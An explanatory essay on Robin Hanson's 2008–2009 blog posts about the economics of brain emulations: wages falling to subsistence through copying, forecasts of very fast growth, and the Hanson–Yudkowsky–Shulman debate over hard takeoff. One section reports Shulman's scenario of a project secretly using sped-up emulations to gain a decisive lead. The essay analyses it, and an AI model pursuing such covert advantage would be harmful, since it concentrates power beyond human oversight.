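# Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias posts on the economics of brain emulation, 2008–2009

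## Brain emulation and Hanson's posts of 2008 and 2009

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. In 2008 and 2009 he used his blog, Overcoming Bias, to ask what would happen if people could copy human brains as software. He expected the copies to take over most work, to multiply until their pay barely covered the cost of running them, and to make the economy grow far faster. Other writers on the blog replied at length, and some accepted much of his economics but thought him naive about power. Hanson later worked the material into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016).

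Hanson trained as a physicist, worked in the aerospace industry and did nine years of AI research before he earned a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997.

### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Earlier writers called it an upload, and Hanson and his readers came to call it an em. Hanson explained to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in June 2008 that making one takes a scan of the brain, models of its cells and enough computing power. The scan has to capture the exact location and type of every part of every neuron, down to the synapses through which neurons signal to each other. Researchers then need a model of each type of part that predicts the signals it sends from the signals it receives. A computer runs these models together, connected as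 the scan shows. If the scan and the models are accurate enough, the simulated brain should respond to any input as the original would have.

Emulating a brain does not require understanding how thinking works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works, as long as he knows the language. In the brain, the "language" is the behavior of small units, such as synapses or cells, each with a limited set of internal states and limited ways of affecting its neighbors. Hanson argued that good enough models of these units must exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable under small disturbances, so a model can miss some details and still produce the same person. He granted that the models might be hard to find and that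 nearly correct ones would have bad results. A brain model that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, for example, would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.

Hanson mostly set aside the question of whether an emulation would feel anything. It would have to act as if it did, because the original does, and he thought that would persuade many people that it had feelings. In a June 2008 thread at Econlib (2008), an economics site, one commenter raised a more practical doubt. He could not see how an emulator that had never lived in his body could catch a baseball as he had learned to. A reader with the pen name TGGP answered that the patterns in the emulator *had* lived in that body. TGGP was right, given the definition of emulation, because the scan copies an adult brain with its skills already in it. For the same reason, a copied worker would need no schooling.

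In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson guessed that fast enough computers and good enough scanners would arrive within a few decades, and that the models of brain cells might take longer. Two projects encouraged him. Blue Brain, a joint effort of IBM and a Swiss university, had modeled a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses, and a Stockholm team had seen realistic behavior in a simulation of 8 million neurons. Both simulations were far smaller than the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, and neither team was trying to copy the brain of an individual animal, which is the hard part of an emulation.

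Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a "roadmap" from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was the fullest technical study of the time. According to its abstract, it grew out of a workshop that the institute held in 2007. IEET's announcement, *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), presented emulation as a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal that seemed achievable with extrapolations of current technology. The feasibility of emulation depends largely on how detailed the model has to be. If modeling the behavior of cells and synapses is enough, the task is enormous but can be specified. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that a simulation would have to go down to the level of molecules, and that the project is therefore infeasible. Hanson's economic analysis doesn't address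 that dispute because it assumes that emulation has succeeded.

### Why Hanson thought economics could handle it

Machine intelligence is usually hard to forecast because nobody knows what the machine would want, but an emulation wants what its original wanted. It likes company and dislikes hardship, it can weigh a wage against the trouble of earning it, and it can take out a loan and worry about the payments. So Hanson thought he could apply the tools economists already use for workers to emulations, changing only the facts about how such workers are created and how they run. In 1994 he found most of the future too unclear to predict, but he thought he could make out the outline of this scenario regardless of what happened before it.

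Copying is the largest change. If engineers can copy an emulation's state to a second machine, they get two identical minds, which diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson estimated in IEEE Spectrum that the first machine would cost perhaps many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers could train a few emulations intensively and then copy the best. An emulation on faster hardware also thinks faster, so the world seems slower to it. Its owner, or the emulation itself, can save its state, leave it idle, send it over a communication line, or restore it after an accident.

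Hanson's forecasts of falling wages and very fast growth both start from the effect of brain emulation on the supply of labor. Labor is most of the economy. Hanson noted that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labor indirectly. Radical nanotechnology, by comparison, would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, a sector that made up less than a tenth of American output.

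Hanson (2009) also complained, in *The economics of brain emulations*, that technologists foresee particular technologies in some detail but then predict the social results from amateur intuition. The complaint has some merit, but his approach relies on emulations keeping human motives, and Hanson himself expected them to be unusual humans, because investors would scan and copy the few people who would work hard and cooperatively through a short, alien life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent on the blog, agreed that emulations belong to the "modified-human family" but drew a gloomier conclusion from it. In his view, the human inheritance included resentment of exploitation, as well as clever people who seem nice at first and then slowly go insane.

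### From a 1994 essay to a blog

The idea of uploading predates Hanson's work. In his 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, he cites a technical report by Ralph Merkle on analyzing large neural structures and a novel by Charles Platt, *The Silicon Man*. He also thanks a long list of people, many from the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology had been arguing over such ideas. Hanson's contribution was to ask how uploads would affect the labor market.

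The essay already contains most of what Hanson wrote about brain emulation in 2008. It argues that if writing a human-level intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design problems there is, computers will probably match the brain's raw power before anyone knows how to program them to think. Hanson's own years in the field gave him the impression that the problem was this hard, though he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. The only human-level software would then be in human heads, and copying it would be the obvious way to put the machines to use. He also discussed falling wages, a population explosion among uploads, and the spread of whatever values made an upload willing to copy itself and work cheaply.

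The main addition in the *Spectrum* article, part of a special issue on the "singularity" (an overwhelming break with past trends), was a history of economic growth that Hanson used to estimate how fast an emulation economy might expand. The magazine made his opening paragraph bolder than he intended. In a June 2008 post, he quoted his last draft, in which our grandchildren's economy "may" follow a break "just as dramatic" as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the published version, he expected a more dramatic break. He ends the post by lamenting that the issue's contributors had hardly answered one another. Only Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularized the word "singularity", responded directly to the others.

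Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about the ways human judgment goes wrong, gave Hanson the argument he had missed. He and Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote much of the blog until Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. In late 2008 they held a long debate there about whether machine intelligence would rise very suddenly, or "go foom". LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* describes it as long-awaited. Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of advanced AI, and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. The institute later published the exchange as a book of the same title (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

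Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, argued with Hanson on his own blog. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on *The Age of Em*, quotes Caplan on how he reacts to Hanson's research. Caplan says that a typical economist's new research makes him think "Eh, maybe" and then he forgets it, while Hanson's makes him think "No way! Impossible!" and he goes on thinking about it for years.

### The posts in order

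The emulation posts do not form a planned series. Several answer somebody else, and they are easier to follow by date.

- June 2008. Hanson announced "Economics of the Singularity" on the blog. On 20 June he followed it with "Outside View of the Singularity", which deals among other things with how unequally past economic transitions had treated those who led and those who lagged.
- October 2008. He posted a note on the Oxford roadmap.
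- 22 November 2008. "Emulations Go Foom" tells the story of a race to build the first emulation, from the investors' first calculations to a world economy that runs on copies. It is the central post on the subject, and Hanson wrote it as a contribution to the debate with Yudkowsky.
- 22 to 24 November 2008. Shulman replied with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", and Miller with "Billion Dollar Bots".
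- 24 November 2008. In *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* Hanson took up how very poor emulations would regard their own deaths.
- September 2009. A run of posts argued that incomes must eventually fall back to subsistence. It includes "Limits to Growth" (22 September) and "This Is the Dream Time".

Rejecting brain emulation outright would answer Hanson's 2008 posts but not those of 2009, which make a wider claim. In a passage that Caplan quoted at Econlib (2009), Hanson gave two separate reasons why incomes must fall. We may learn to make people much faster, "as in brain ems", or economic growth may drop below the rate at which populations can grow. The second reason does not require emulations. Caplan was baffled and asked why growth could not go on forever in virtual reality, since economics is about value and not matter. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, replied that virtual pleasures,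 however enjoyable, could not be worth that much more than real ones. *This is the Dream Time* describes the present as remote descendants might see it and does not mention emulation. On the blog Unenumerated, *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) likewise discussed the series as a forecast for humans and posthumans in general.

The word "em" dates from the comments on "Emulations Go Foom". Hanson had used "uploads" in 1994 and mostly "robots" in *Spectrum*. In the November post he said he would call emulations "bots". In the comments he said he was sure they would have some short name other than "human", and offered "ems" if people disliked "bots". Yudkowsky accepted, though he asked what had been wrong with "uploads". Hanson wrote of "a willing em volunteer" in his next long comment, and he kept the word for the book.

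### What the forecast assumed

Yudkowsky's sharpest complaint in that thread was moral. The post describes engineers trying shortcuts on a running mind and checking whether it stays sane, and he thought an economist should at least mention it when a business plan involves torture and murder. Hanson answered that he had not been making ethical claims. He saw nothing obviously wrong with experiments on a volunteer, and said that, if it mattered, he preferred free ems who rent or borrow their bodies. To readers worried about slavery he quoted his own article, in which he had written that emulations might be illegal workers, property, tenants or debtors, depending on local politics, and that his conclusions did not depend much on which.

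Hanson did not always separate prediction from advice so sharply. In 1994 he told politicians to tax uploads if they must but not to ban them, warned against treating uploads as property, and encouraged researchers to help speed up the technology. His predictions can be judged without that advice, but the advice shows that he cared about the outcome.

The other limit, which matters more now, is that the November scenario assumed emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence". Hanson told his commenters this and said that the odds of it were a matter for other posts. Earlier in the thread, Shulman had asked when hand-written AI would arrive, given vast numbers of sped-up researchers to work on it. Hanson had already conceded in his 1994 essay that competitive AI, or the ability to redesign minds substantially, would end the upload era and make many of the essay's conclusions obsolete.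 In an October 2010 post, reprinted in the collection *Our Past*, he still called ems his "best guess for the next big transition". In a May 2015 grant proposal, he listed emulation alongside two other routes to human-level AI, a steady accumulation of software tools and a breakthrough in the design of minds, and proposed to study the steady accumulation.

Other AI came first. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the capable AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks that companies train on very large amounts of data, not copies of anyone's brain. In *Spectrum*, Hanson had guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain rather than try to understand the mind. He seems to have been half right, since training a network doesn't require a theory of the mind either, but it turned out to be much easier than scanning a brain. His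 estimate that emulation was at least a few decades away in 2008 could still be right. But an em switched on today would look for work in an economy that already has capable machines, a case Hanson excluded by assumption in the November post.

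## Why copying would push wages to subsistence

An employer who wants another good worker today has to bid one away from somebody else. Higher pay may draw more people into a trade over time, but a new adult takes about twenty years to raise and train, and this delay is a major reason wages stay up. Ems can be copied without that delay. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware, energy and space cost, somebody can profit by making another. Each copy adds to the supply of labor and lowers what the next one can earn, so copying continues until the wage only just covers the running cost, which is subsistence for an em. Hanson later pointed out on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that human wages have also been near subsistence for most of history.

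Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people work with a fixed stock of land and buildings and produce $10 million a year. Half goes to them as wages and half to the owners of the land and buildings. Suppose also that output grows with the square root of the number of workers, so four times as many workers produce twice as much, and that an em costs $10,000 a year to run.

| Workers | Wage per worker | Total output | Owners' income |
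|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 400 | $25,000 | $20 million | $10 million |
| 2,500 | $10,000 | $50 million | $25 million |

Copying stops at 2,500 workers because one more copy would earn less than it costs to run. By then, output and owners' income have risen fivefold, and the wage has fallen to a fifth of its original level. If the running cost then halves to $5,000, copying resumes until there are 10,000 workers earning $5,000 each.

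How the original 100 people fare depends on what they own. If they own the land and buildings in equal shares, each person's income rises from $100,000 a year to $260,000 when the wage falls to $10,000. If they own nothing, each person's income falls from $50,000 to $10,000, which may be enough to run an em but not to feed a person.

A government could try to keep wages from falling to subsistence by limiting copies. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson considered laws that ban such machines, or that allow only those "born" with enough wealth to live at leisure. He thought that without harsh worldwide enforcement, profits would create a large black market, and huge numbers of poor ems would exist anyway. The forecast depends heavily on this claim, which is more about politics than economics, because anyone who could limit the number of copies could hold the wage above the running cost.

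### Why machines raise wages before they lower them

Machinery has mostly raised human pay for two centuries, so it isn't obvious why smarter machines should lower it. Hanson addressed this in IEEE Spectrum by comparing tasks to a landscape partly covered by an ocean. The tasks people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and those machines do best are underwater. As machines improve, the water rises. People lose the tasks it covers, but cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, for example, saddle makers and stable hands earned less, while machinists and car designers earned more.

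So far the gains have usually been larger than the losses. Hanson worried that ems would change this. An em's abilities should be close to a person's on most tasks, so once ems are almost cheap enough to compete, a small further drop in cost would let them take over a huge number of jobs at once.

He had worked out the mathematics about a decade earlier. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard growth model and changed it as little as he could. Output Y is

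Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents show how much each input matters. Hanson's change was to let L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is labor by machines that can replace humans.

While machine workers cost too much, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, a constant fraction of output per person. Cheaper ordinary computers raise output, so they also raise wages. Once computers are cheap enough, investors start to build machine workers, and continue until these earn the same return as ordinary computers. The wage then equals the yearly cost of owning a computer, which is the interest on its price plus the value it loses as new ones get cheaper. A human in the same job can't charge more than that. With steady interest rates, if computer prices halve every two years,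 wages do too.

Hanson chose exponents of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, which he considered conservative. He assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, this economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, and wages rise by nearly 3% a year. With machine workers, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, while wages halve every two years. By the same equations, the number of workers doubles about every ten months.

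Humans can still grow rich in this model. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, including a claim on what the machines earn, their income grows as fast as the economy. But Hanson assumes the constant fraction, and his equations don't show how people who live on wages today would acquire any capital.

The model also allows human wages to keep rising. Customers may value being served by a real person, and if such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, human wages rise along with world output and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a more realistic version, Hanson ranks all jobs by how much better humans are at them than machines, and computers take over the jobs in order, starting with those where the human advantage is smallest. The human wage then equals the machine wage multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border between human and machine work. Human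 wages can keep rising if that advantage keeps growing as computers take over more jobs. If the advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. With ems the ceiling should be low, since an em has the abilities of the person it copies.

In this version, computers can take over jobs quickly even though no single invention triggers the change. If the human advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way along the line of jobs as it is one quarter of the way along, computers could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. In that calculation, output per person grows by 22% a year over those four years.

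Hanson assumes that machines take no time to build, never wear out, and fall in price at a steady rate forever. That fall in price makes wages fall forever too. If computers stopped getting cheaper, wages would level off at whatever a worker's hardware then cost.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar result in a 2025 paper about an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In his model, a person's wage settles at what the computing power needed to replace them could earn in its best alternative use. Labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero because computing power grows faster than the population. People can still earn a good wage if replacing them takes a lot of valuable computing, so the low wages in Hanson's forecast depend on hardware becoming very cheap.

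### Limits to growth without emulation

Hanson's other argument for low incomes, in *Nature is Doomed*, would hold even if nobody ever copied a brain. Bryan Caplan quoted from the post at the start of their exchange. Hanson expected emulation to allow very fast population growth within a century or two, but he called this "tangential". He argued that wages have risen because the economy has grown faster than anyone can produce well-trained people. In his view, that can't last, because people will eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and the speed of light limits how fast they can reach more atoms. Economic growth then has to fall below the rate at which population can grow.

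Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's starting point in "Limits to Growth", which is about ten billion people and an economy that doubles roughly every 15 years. Ten thousand years allows about 667 doublings, which would multiply the economy by a little under 10^201. Hanson rounds this to 10^200. He compares it with about 10^57 atoms in the solar system and 10^70 in the galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years. Ten billion people times 10^200 is 10^210, so each of the galaxy's 10^70 atoms would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

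Errors in the inputs barely change the result. If Hanson had undercounted the atoms by a factor of a trillion, there would be room for about 40 more doublings, or 600 more years of growth.

Caplan thought that growth could continue in virtual reality. He expected Hanson to object that computing power would be too scarce, and answered in advance at Econlib that nobody cares whether a simulation is accurate down to the microscopic level. Several of his readers still thought computing power was a problem. Rolf Andreassen pointed out that physics limits how efficient a simulation can be, and that the matter within reach grows only with the cube of time, which any steady doubling soon overtakes. A reader called Matt thought the Malthusian choice would remain in a simulation, since the same computing capacity can run more minds or give the existing minds a better world. The economist Tyler Cowen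 asked whether Caplan was helping Hanson's case, because virtual people might be the easiest people to produce.

Caplan then considered an extreme case in *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009). The universe contains one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, in which anything he thinks of happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely greater than ours.

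Hanson used a gamble to explain why he thought virtual pleasures could not be worth so much more than real ones. It involves a person living at subsistence who values income by its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk. This person is offered today's average income, twenty times higher, for certain. If a living standard 10^140 times subsistence were possible, he should choose instead to roll 69 ten-sided dice and win that living standard only if every die came up 1.

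The arithmetic is right, though it depends on the square-root relationship still holding at incomes nobody has ever had. If extra income stops adding much satisfaction, Hanson's case gets stronger, because then the value of an economy can't keep doubling either. One of Caplan's readers, Jordan Amdahl, made the related point that someone who satisfies infinitely many wishes, each worth less than the one before, may still end up with a finite total. Caplan's example also has a population of one, while Hanson's forecast depends on how many people there are.

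### The rich era as an exception

Even very slow economic growth cannot continue forever. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. The end of growth would not make anyone poor if population stopped growing too. Families in rich countries have become small, but some groups, such as the Hutterites and the Mormons, have kept growing much faster than their neighbors. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson expected groups like these to outgrow the economy in the long run unless strong central controls prevented it.

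The essay treats the present as a short exception between two long poor ages. Hanson thought our distant descendants would, like our hunting ancestors, live near subsistence in a fragmented world where little changes, though he expected them to be basically happy. He thought they would be struck most by our delusions. People as rich as we are can hold false beliefs and spend money on useless things without much harm to themselves, and one of his examples is that we have far fewer children than we could afford. A commenter doubted that everyone will be free to have children, and thought that whoever is in charge will restrict births wherever they cause trouble. Hanson's remark about central controls already allows for that, so the two differed mainly over how likely such controls are.

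Hanson returned to the essay in 2024 in *Dreamtime Drift*, where he wrote that he had nearly identified his current worry, "cultural drift". He worries that cultures now change fast while few of them remain and there is little competition to weed out bad changes. In 2009 he had seen the loss of variety and the weaker selection, but he had missed the faster change within cultures and let the subject of delusions distract him. He also had not considered how painful a return to adaptive behavior might be. The 2024 post doesn't withdraw the forecast of low incomes, but it makes the transition to them sound worse.

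Caplan eventually accepted much of this for "flesh-and-blood lives". In a third post at Econlib, he added that more people need not lower incomes any time soon, since population and income have risen together so far. He also suggested that a family can protect itself by having fewer children and leaving them a trust that owns land and capital. More fertile families will outnumber its descendants, but the descendants need not die out. Hanson's model of machine workers leads to much the same advice. In both cases, the weakness is one that a reader noted, that a large poor majority may decide to share out the wealth of a small rich minority.

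Caplan's last caveat was about the word "subsistence". If raising a child is so expensive, the average person may be able to afford only two and still have plenty of cheap entertainment, and anyone who gives up a child could buy a great deal of fun. This argument applies to humans who choose between children and other spending, but it applies less to an em whose whole wage pays for the hardware it runs on.

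### Ways to avoid subsistence

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that anyone could be so sure about the far future, and listed six ways humanity might escape. Hanson replied that he was offering best estimates, not near-certainties, and that his claims were mostly about median rather than average income.

Two of the six rely on limiting population. A singleton could limit it everywhere, which Hanson had in effect granted. Or strong defenses might let single nations, or even families, limit their own populations and keep everyone else out. Hanson agreed that this could keep the median high inside those nations but said it would not keep the world median high. Dai answered that it would if something else led most nations to limit their populations. He suggested that competition might favor small, well-equipped populations, because a nation that spends too much on raising people and too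 little on building machines loses power to its rivals. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory, which does not refute Dai's argument.

Dai also thought that growth might have no limit, since we don't fully understand physics or value. He reminded Hanson of Hanson's own earlier statement, "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom". Hanson said that he could not prove there was a limit but could estimate one from the best current physics.

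Another possibility was that memes, ideas that spread from person to person, might draw people's time and money away from having children. Hanson objected that the same argument would count against spending on anything else that doesn't spread memes, and asked why having children could not be a good way to spread them. *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* takes up the same hope, that culture may keep evolving faster than genes can adapt, and lists two problems with it. Memes also compete and may run into Malthusian limits of their own, and computerized minds, which would include ems, might reproduce and evolve as fast as culture does.

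Dai's remaining suggestion for how wages could stay above subsistence was that disease, war, natural disasters or something stranger might regularly keep the population down. The survivors would be better off, but this is not a desirable solution.

The choice between median and average matters because the two can be far apart. In the invented example above, the typical worker ends up with $10,000 a year, but output per worker is $20,000, because the owners take half. Dai objected that if one person had half of the world's income and everybody else lived at subsistence, that person could still save a good part of nature. Hanson said he used the median because theory predicts it more clearly. That is a fair reason for a forecaster, but "incomes fall to subsistence" then describes the typical mind and leaves out how rich the owners are.

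Without emulation, the argument that wages will fall to subsistence depends largely on whether children inherit the wish for large families, through genes or upbringing. One reader pointed to the Amish, whose numbers have grown exponentially for decades even though their young people are exposed to modern life. Another replied that birth rates fell steeply with industrialization, so circumstances seem to outweigh inheritance, and that a group may lose more of its members as it grows and spreads out. A few generations of Amish growth is too little evidence to predict what will happen over ten thousand years. The argument from copying requires only that a few people be willing to have themselves copied.

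A reader called taw disputed the history behind the forecast, saying he saw little evidence that most past societies had lived close to the Malthusian limit. He argued that medieval Europe took centuries to regain its Roman population even though land was plentiful and labor scarce, and that living standards rose in the High Middle Ages while population roughly doubled. Hanson replied that income per person had grown at a rate very near zero over a million years, that Malthusian theory predicts exactly this, and that taw should name a theory that does better. Another reader suggested that much of the empty land had been too dangerous to farm, and cited studies that found English wages rose after the Black Death, as Malthusian theory predicts.

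Both can be right, because an average near zero over a million years is compatible with centuries in which people lived well above the limit. Taw's examples show that human populations can take a very long time to fill the room they have. They grow slowly because people take twenty years to grow up and because raiders, plagues and bad harvests keep setting them back, but a factory making ems would have few of those delays.

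## How fast the change would come and who would lead it

Cheap copying is a reason to expect fast growth, but Hanson took his estimate of the rate from economic history. In IEEE Spectrum he divided the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. During about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from some 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. Hanson wrote that if the next mode brought a similar jump, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

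Hanson expected the switch to faster growth to be quick. If it were as gradual, in proportion, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from normal growth. It might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

### The arithmetic and the data

Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Both ends of Hanson's range are shorter than these figures, and he doesn't explain the difference in the main text of the article.

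The explanation is probably in an older paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which Hanson fitted two models to the same data. In the model he preferred, the world is still in the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry, and the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, not 15. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives about 38 days and 9 days, which is close to "a week to a month". The article's date for the next transition also fits this explanation. Hanson counted ten doublings of the industrial economy so far and said that if it lasted for 16, the next transition would come around 2075. At 15 years each, the six remaining doublings would take until almost 2100.

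The forecast depends on the choice of model. Hanson preferred the one that gave a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, because it fitted the whole record slightly better. The other, a simple sum of growth curves with a 15-year industrial doubling time, gave a range of about 18 days to four years. The preferred model did worse when he tested both on data that stopped in 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold and the actual figure was 37-fold. In June 1998, when he announced an early version of this work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his range was one month to four years.

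The data for the distant past are also weak. The economic historian Bradford DeLong had derived early output from estimates of population, and Hanson replaced the oldest of those with two newer ones. The 250-fold jump therefore rests on very few numbers. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". One blog reader was puzzled that DeLong's estimates show the least growth between classical Greece and the fall of Rome. Another pointed out that estimates of the early Native American population differ by a factor of about 30.

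Others have looked at similar figures and seen no separate growth modes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a growth rate that rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, though growth has fallen well behind that trend in the last half-century. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls Hanson's approach the only one of its kind and fits a single accelerating curve instead. On that curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations, and output becomes infinite around 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast. A smooth curve still allows for a great acceleration, but it removes the basis for expecting a jump of 60 to 250 times because there are no steps to measure.

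Hanson offered economic reasons for faster growth. He thought that fast copying alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. Falling computer prices would add to that, and computers would improve faster once more people were using and studying them. None of these reasons yields a doubling time in weeks, and his own growth model with machine workers gave a doubling time of 18 months. A reader at Econlib asked what a monthly doubling could mean. Kling (2008), the economist who ran the discussion, answered that the world would produce twice as much real output each month, and that the growth of the last 50 years would have looked just as ridiculous in 1500.

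### The race in "Emulations Go Foom"

The November 2008 post, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, is about who would lead during this change. Hanson starts with investors. He argues that an em has little direct value if it costs more to run than any human wage, after allowing for its speed, but that exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Even a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success might therefore be good for society, but nobody who controls a trillion dollars would believe the people proposing it. Once a 1% chance costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try.

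In Hanson's scenario, most emulation projects fail. They first need an emulation, or "em", accurate enough to hold a conversation, and few investors will put up with ten years of losses. Others learn from the failures what not to try, and eventually one project makes an em that is clearly sane and cooperative. When the news spreads, investors put enormous sums into its rivals. If there were many different ways to emulate a brain, those rivals might have to start again with new equipment, but Hanson couldn't imagine that many, so he estimated that the leader would be at most about a year ahead.

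The leader's next job would be to make the em cheaper by simplifying the emulation. Hanson expected that the cost could easily be cut by several orders of magnitude, and that after that there would be only many small savings. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the brain works, and thought anyone who could would also be able to make the ems smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than necessary. That is a good reason to expect large savings from leaving out detail, which takes less understanding than improving a mind.

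Hanson expected sales to begin once an em cost well below the pay of some profession whose members were available to scan. Selling ems might leak secrets, but he thought the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators and customers would still need months or years to accept ems and reorganize work around them. Different teams might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell ems, and to make them really cheap. The winners might make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as Britain once did. Fast ems would work to improve emulations and chips. As the easy improvements ran out, the economy would settle into steady growth at a faster rate than before.

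### Why Hanson expected small leads

Hanson's main reason was that information leaks. Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions. Farmers and industrialists could copy each other, so the first to farm or industrialize gained much less. He had argued this in June in *Outside View of Singularity*, adding that trading partners tend to rise together. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal on everybody else. A reader objected that farms and factories are easy to copy, but a company can keep a program on its own server, where nobody else can examine it.

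Hanson also used the example of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools. He understood what such tools would look like long before others did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case differed in how quickly a project's output becomes its own input. An em could do an engineer's work itself, whereas a better mouse only helps an engineer a little.

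### Shulman's model of a leader that keeps its ems

Carl Shulman based his reply on that difference. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* he considers what happens once an em engineer costs less than a human one. Until then, a few thousand people of mixed ability have been doing the work and are still making good progress. From then on, the project can copy its best engineers, run them fast enough to catch up on any subject, and put millions of them to work, so the amount of hardware limits the project rather than the number of experts.

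Shulman described the model mostly in words, and a reader asked for equations. If s is the research done so far, h the hardware, and e the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, then

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Ems do the research, so its pace depends on how many of them there are, and that number depends on how efficient past research has made them. Shulman holds h fixed in the short run, so the outcome then depends on how e rises with s.

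Suppose the ems can at first do as much research in a year as everyone has done before them, and let total research, s, equal 1 at the start. If efficiency, e, is proportional to the square root of s, then s = (1 + t/2)², with t in years. Doubling efficiency then takes four times as much total research but only doubles the number of researchers, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If e is proportional to s, research grows exponentially and efficiency doubles at a steady interval. If e is proportional to s squared, then s = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year.

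| Efficiency proportional to | First three doublings of efficiency, in months | Gain after one year | Gain after one year with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 24, 48, 96 | 1.5-fold | 6-fold |
| s | 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 | 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold |
| s² | 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 | explodes at 12 months | explodes after 5 weeks |

Physical limits would stop a real explosion, but the table shows how large an advantage a one-year lead could give. Shulman claimed that steady doubling requires a different function e for every amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware turns it into an explosion. That is too strong for these examples, where more hardware speeds up all three cases without changing their type. But the middle case would then double steadily every 25 days, which is fast enough to win a race.

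Hanson expected easy savings followed by hard ones, which implies rapid progress at first and slower progress later. Shulman could then be right about the first year and Hanson about the years after it. The final gap between competitors would depend on whether the leader got through the rapid phase before its rivals had ems of their own.

Shulman thought a government could give a project much of the country's server capacity, and that a private firm could use sped-up ems to write books, music and games and sell them online without saying who made them, or could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires. Readers who discussed the post again in *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* disagreed about whether the hardware would be easy to get. One assumed anybody could rent computing by the second, and another replied that the most advanced computation often needs custom machines, which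 take time to build.

### The opportunity-cost exchange

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He said that selling ems would make a firm rich, but anyone else with money could invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever has the cheapest ems can do the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is the value of a thing in its best alternative use.

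Suppose the leader can run an em engineer for $10,000 a year and rent it out for $100,000. Keeping the engineer in its own laboratory costs the leader $100,000 in lost rent. A rival would pay the same amount to hire it, so the leader's research is no cheaper than anyone else's. Hanson added that firms would join big cooperatives if buying from oneself at cost were a great advantage, but that conglomerates often do better when they split up.

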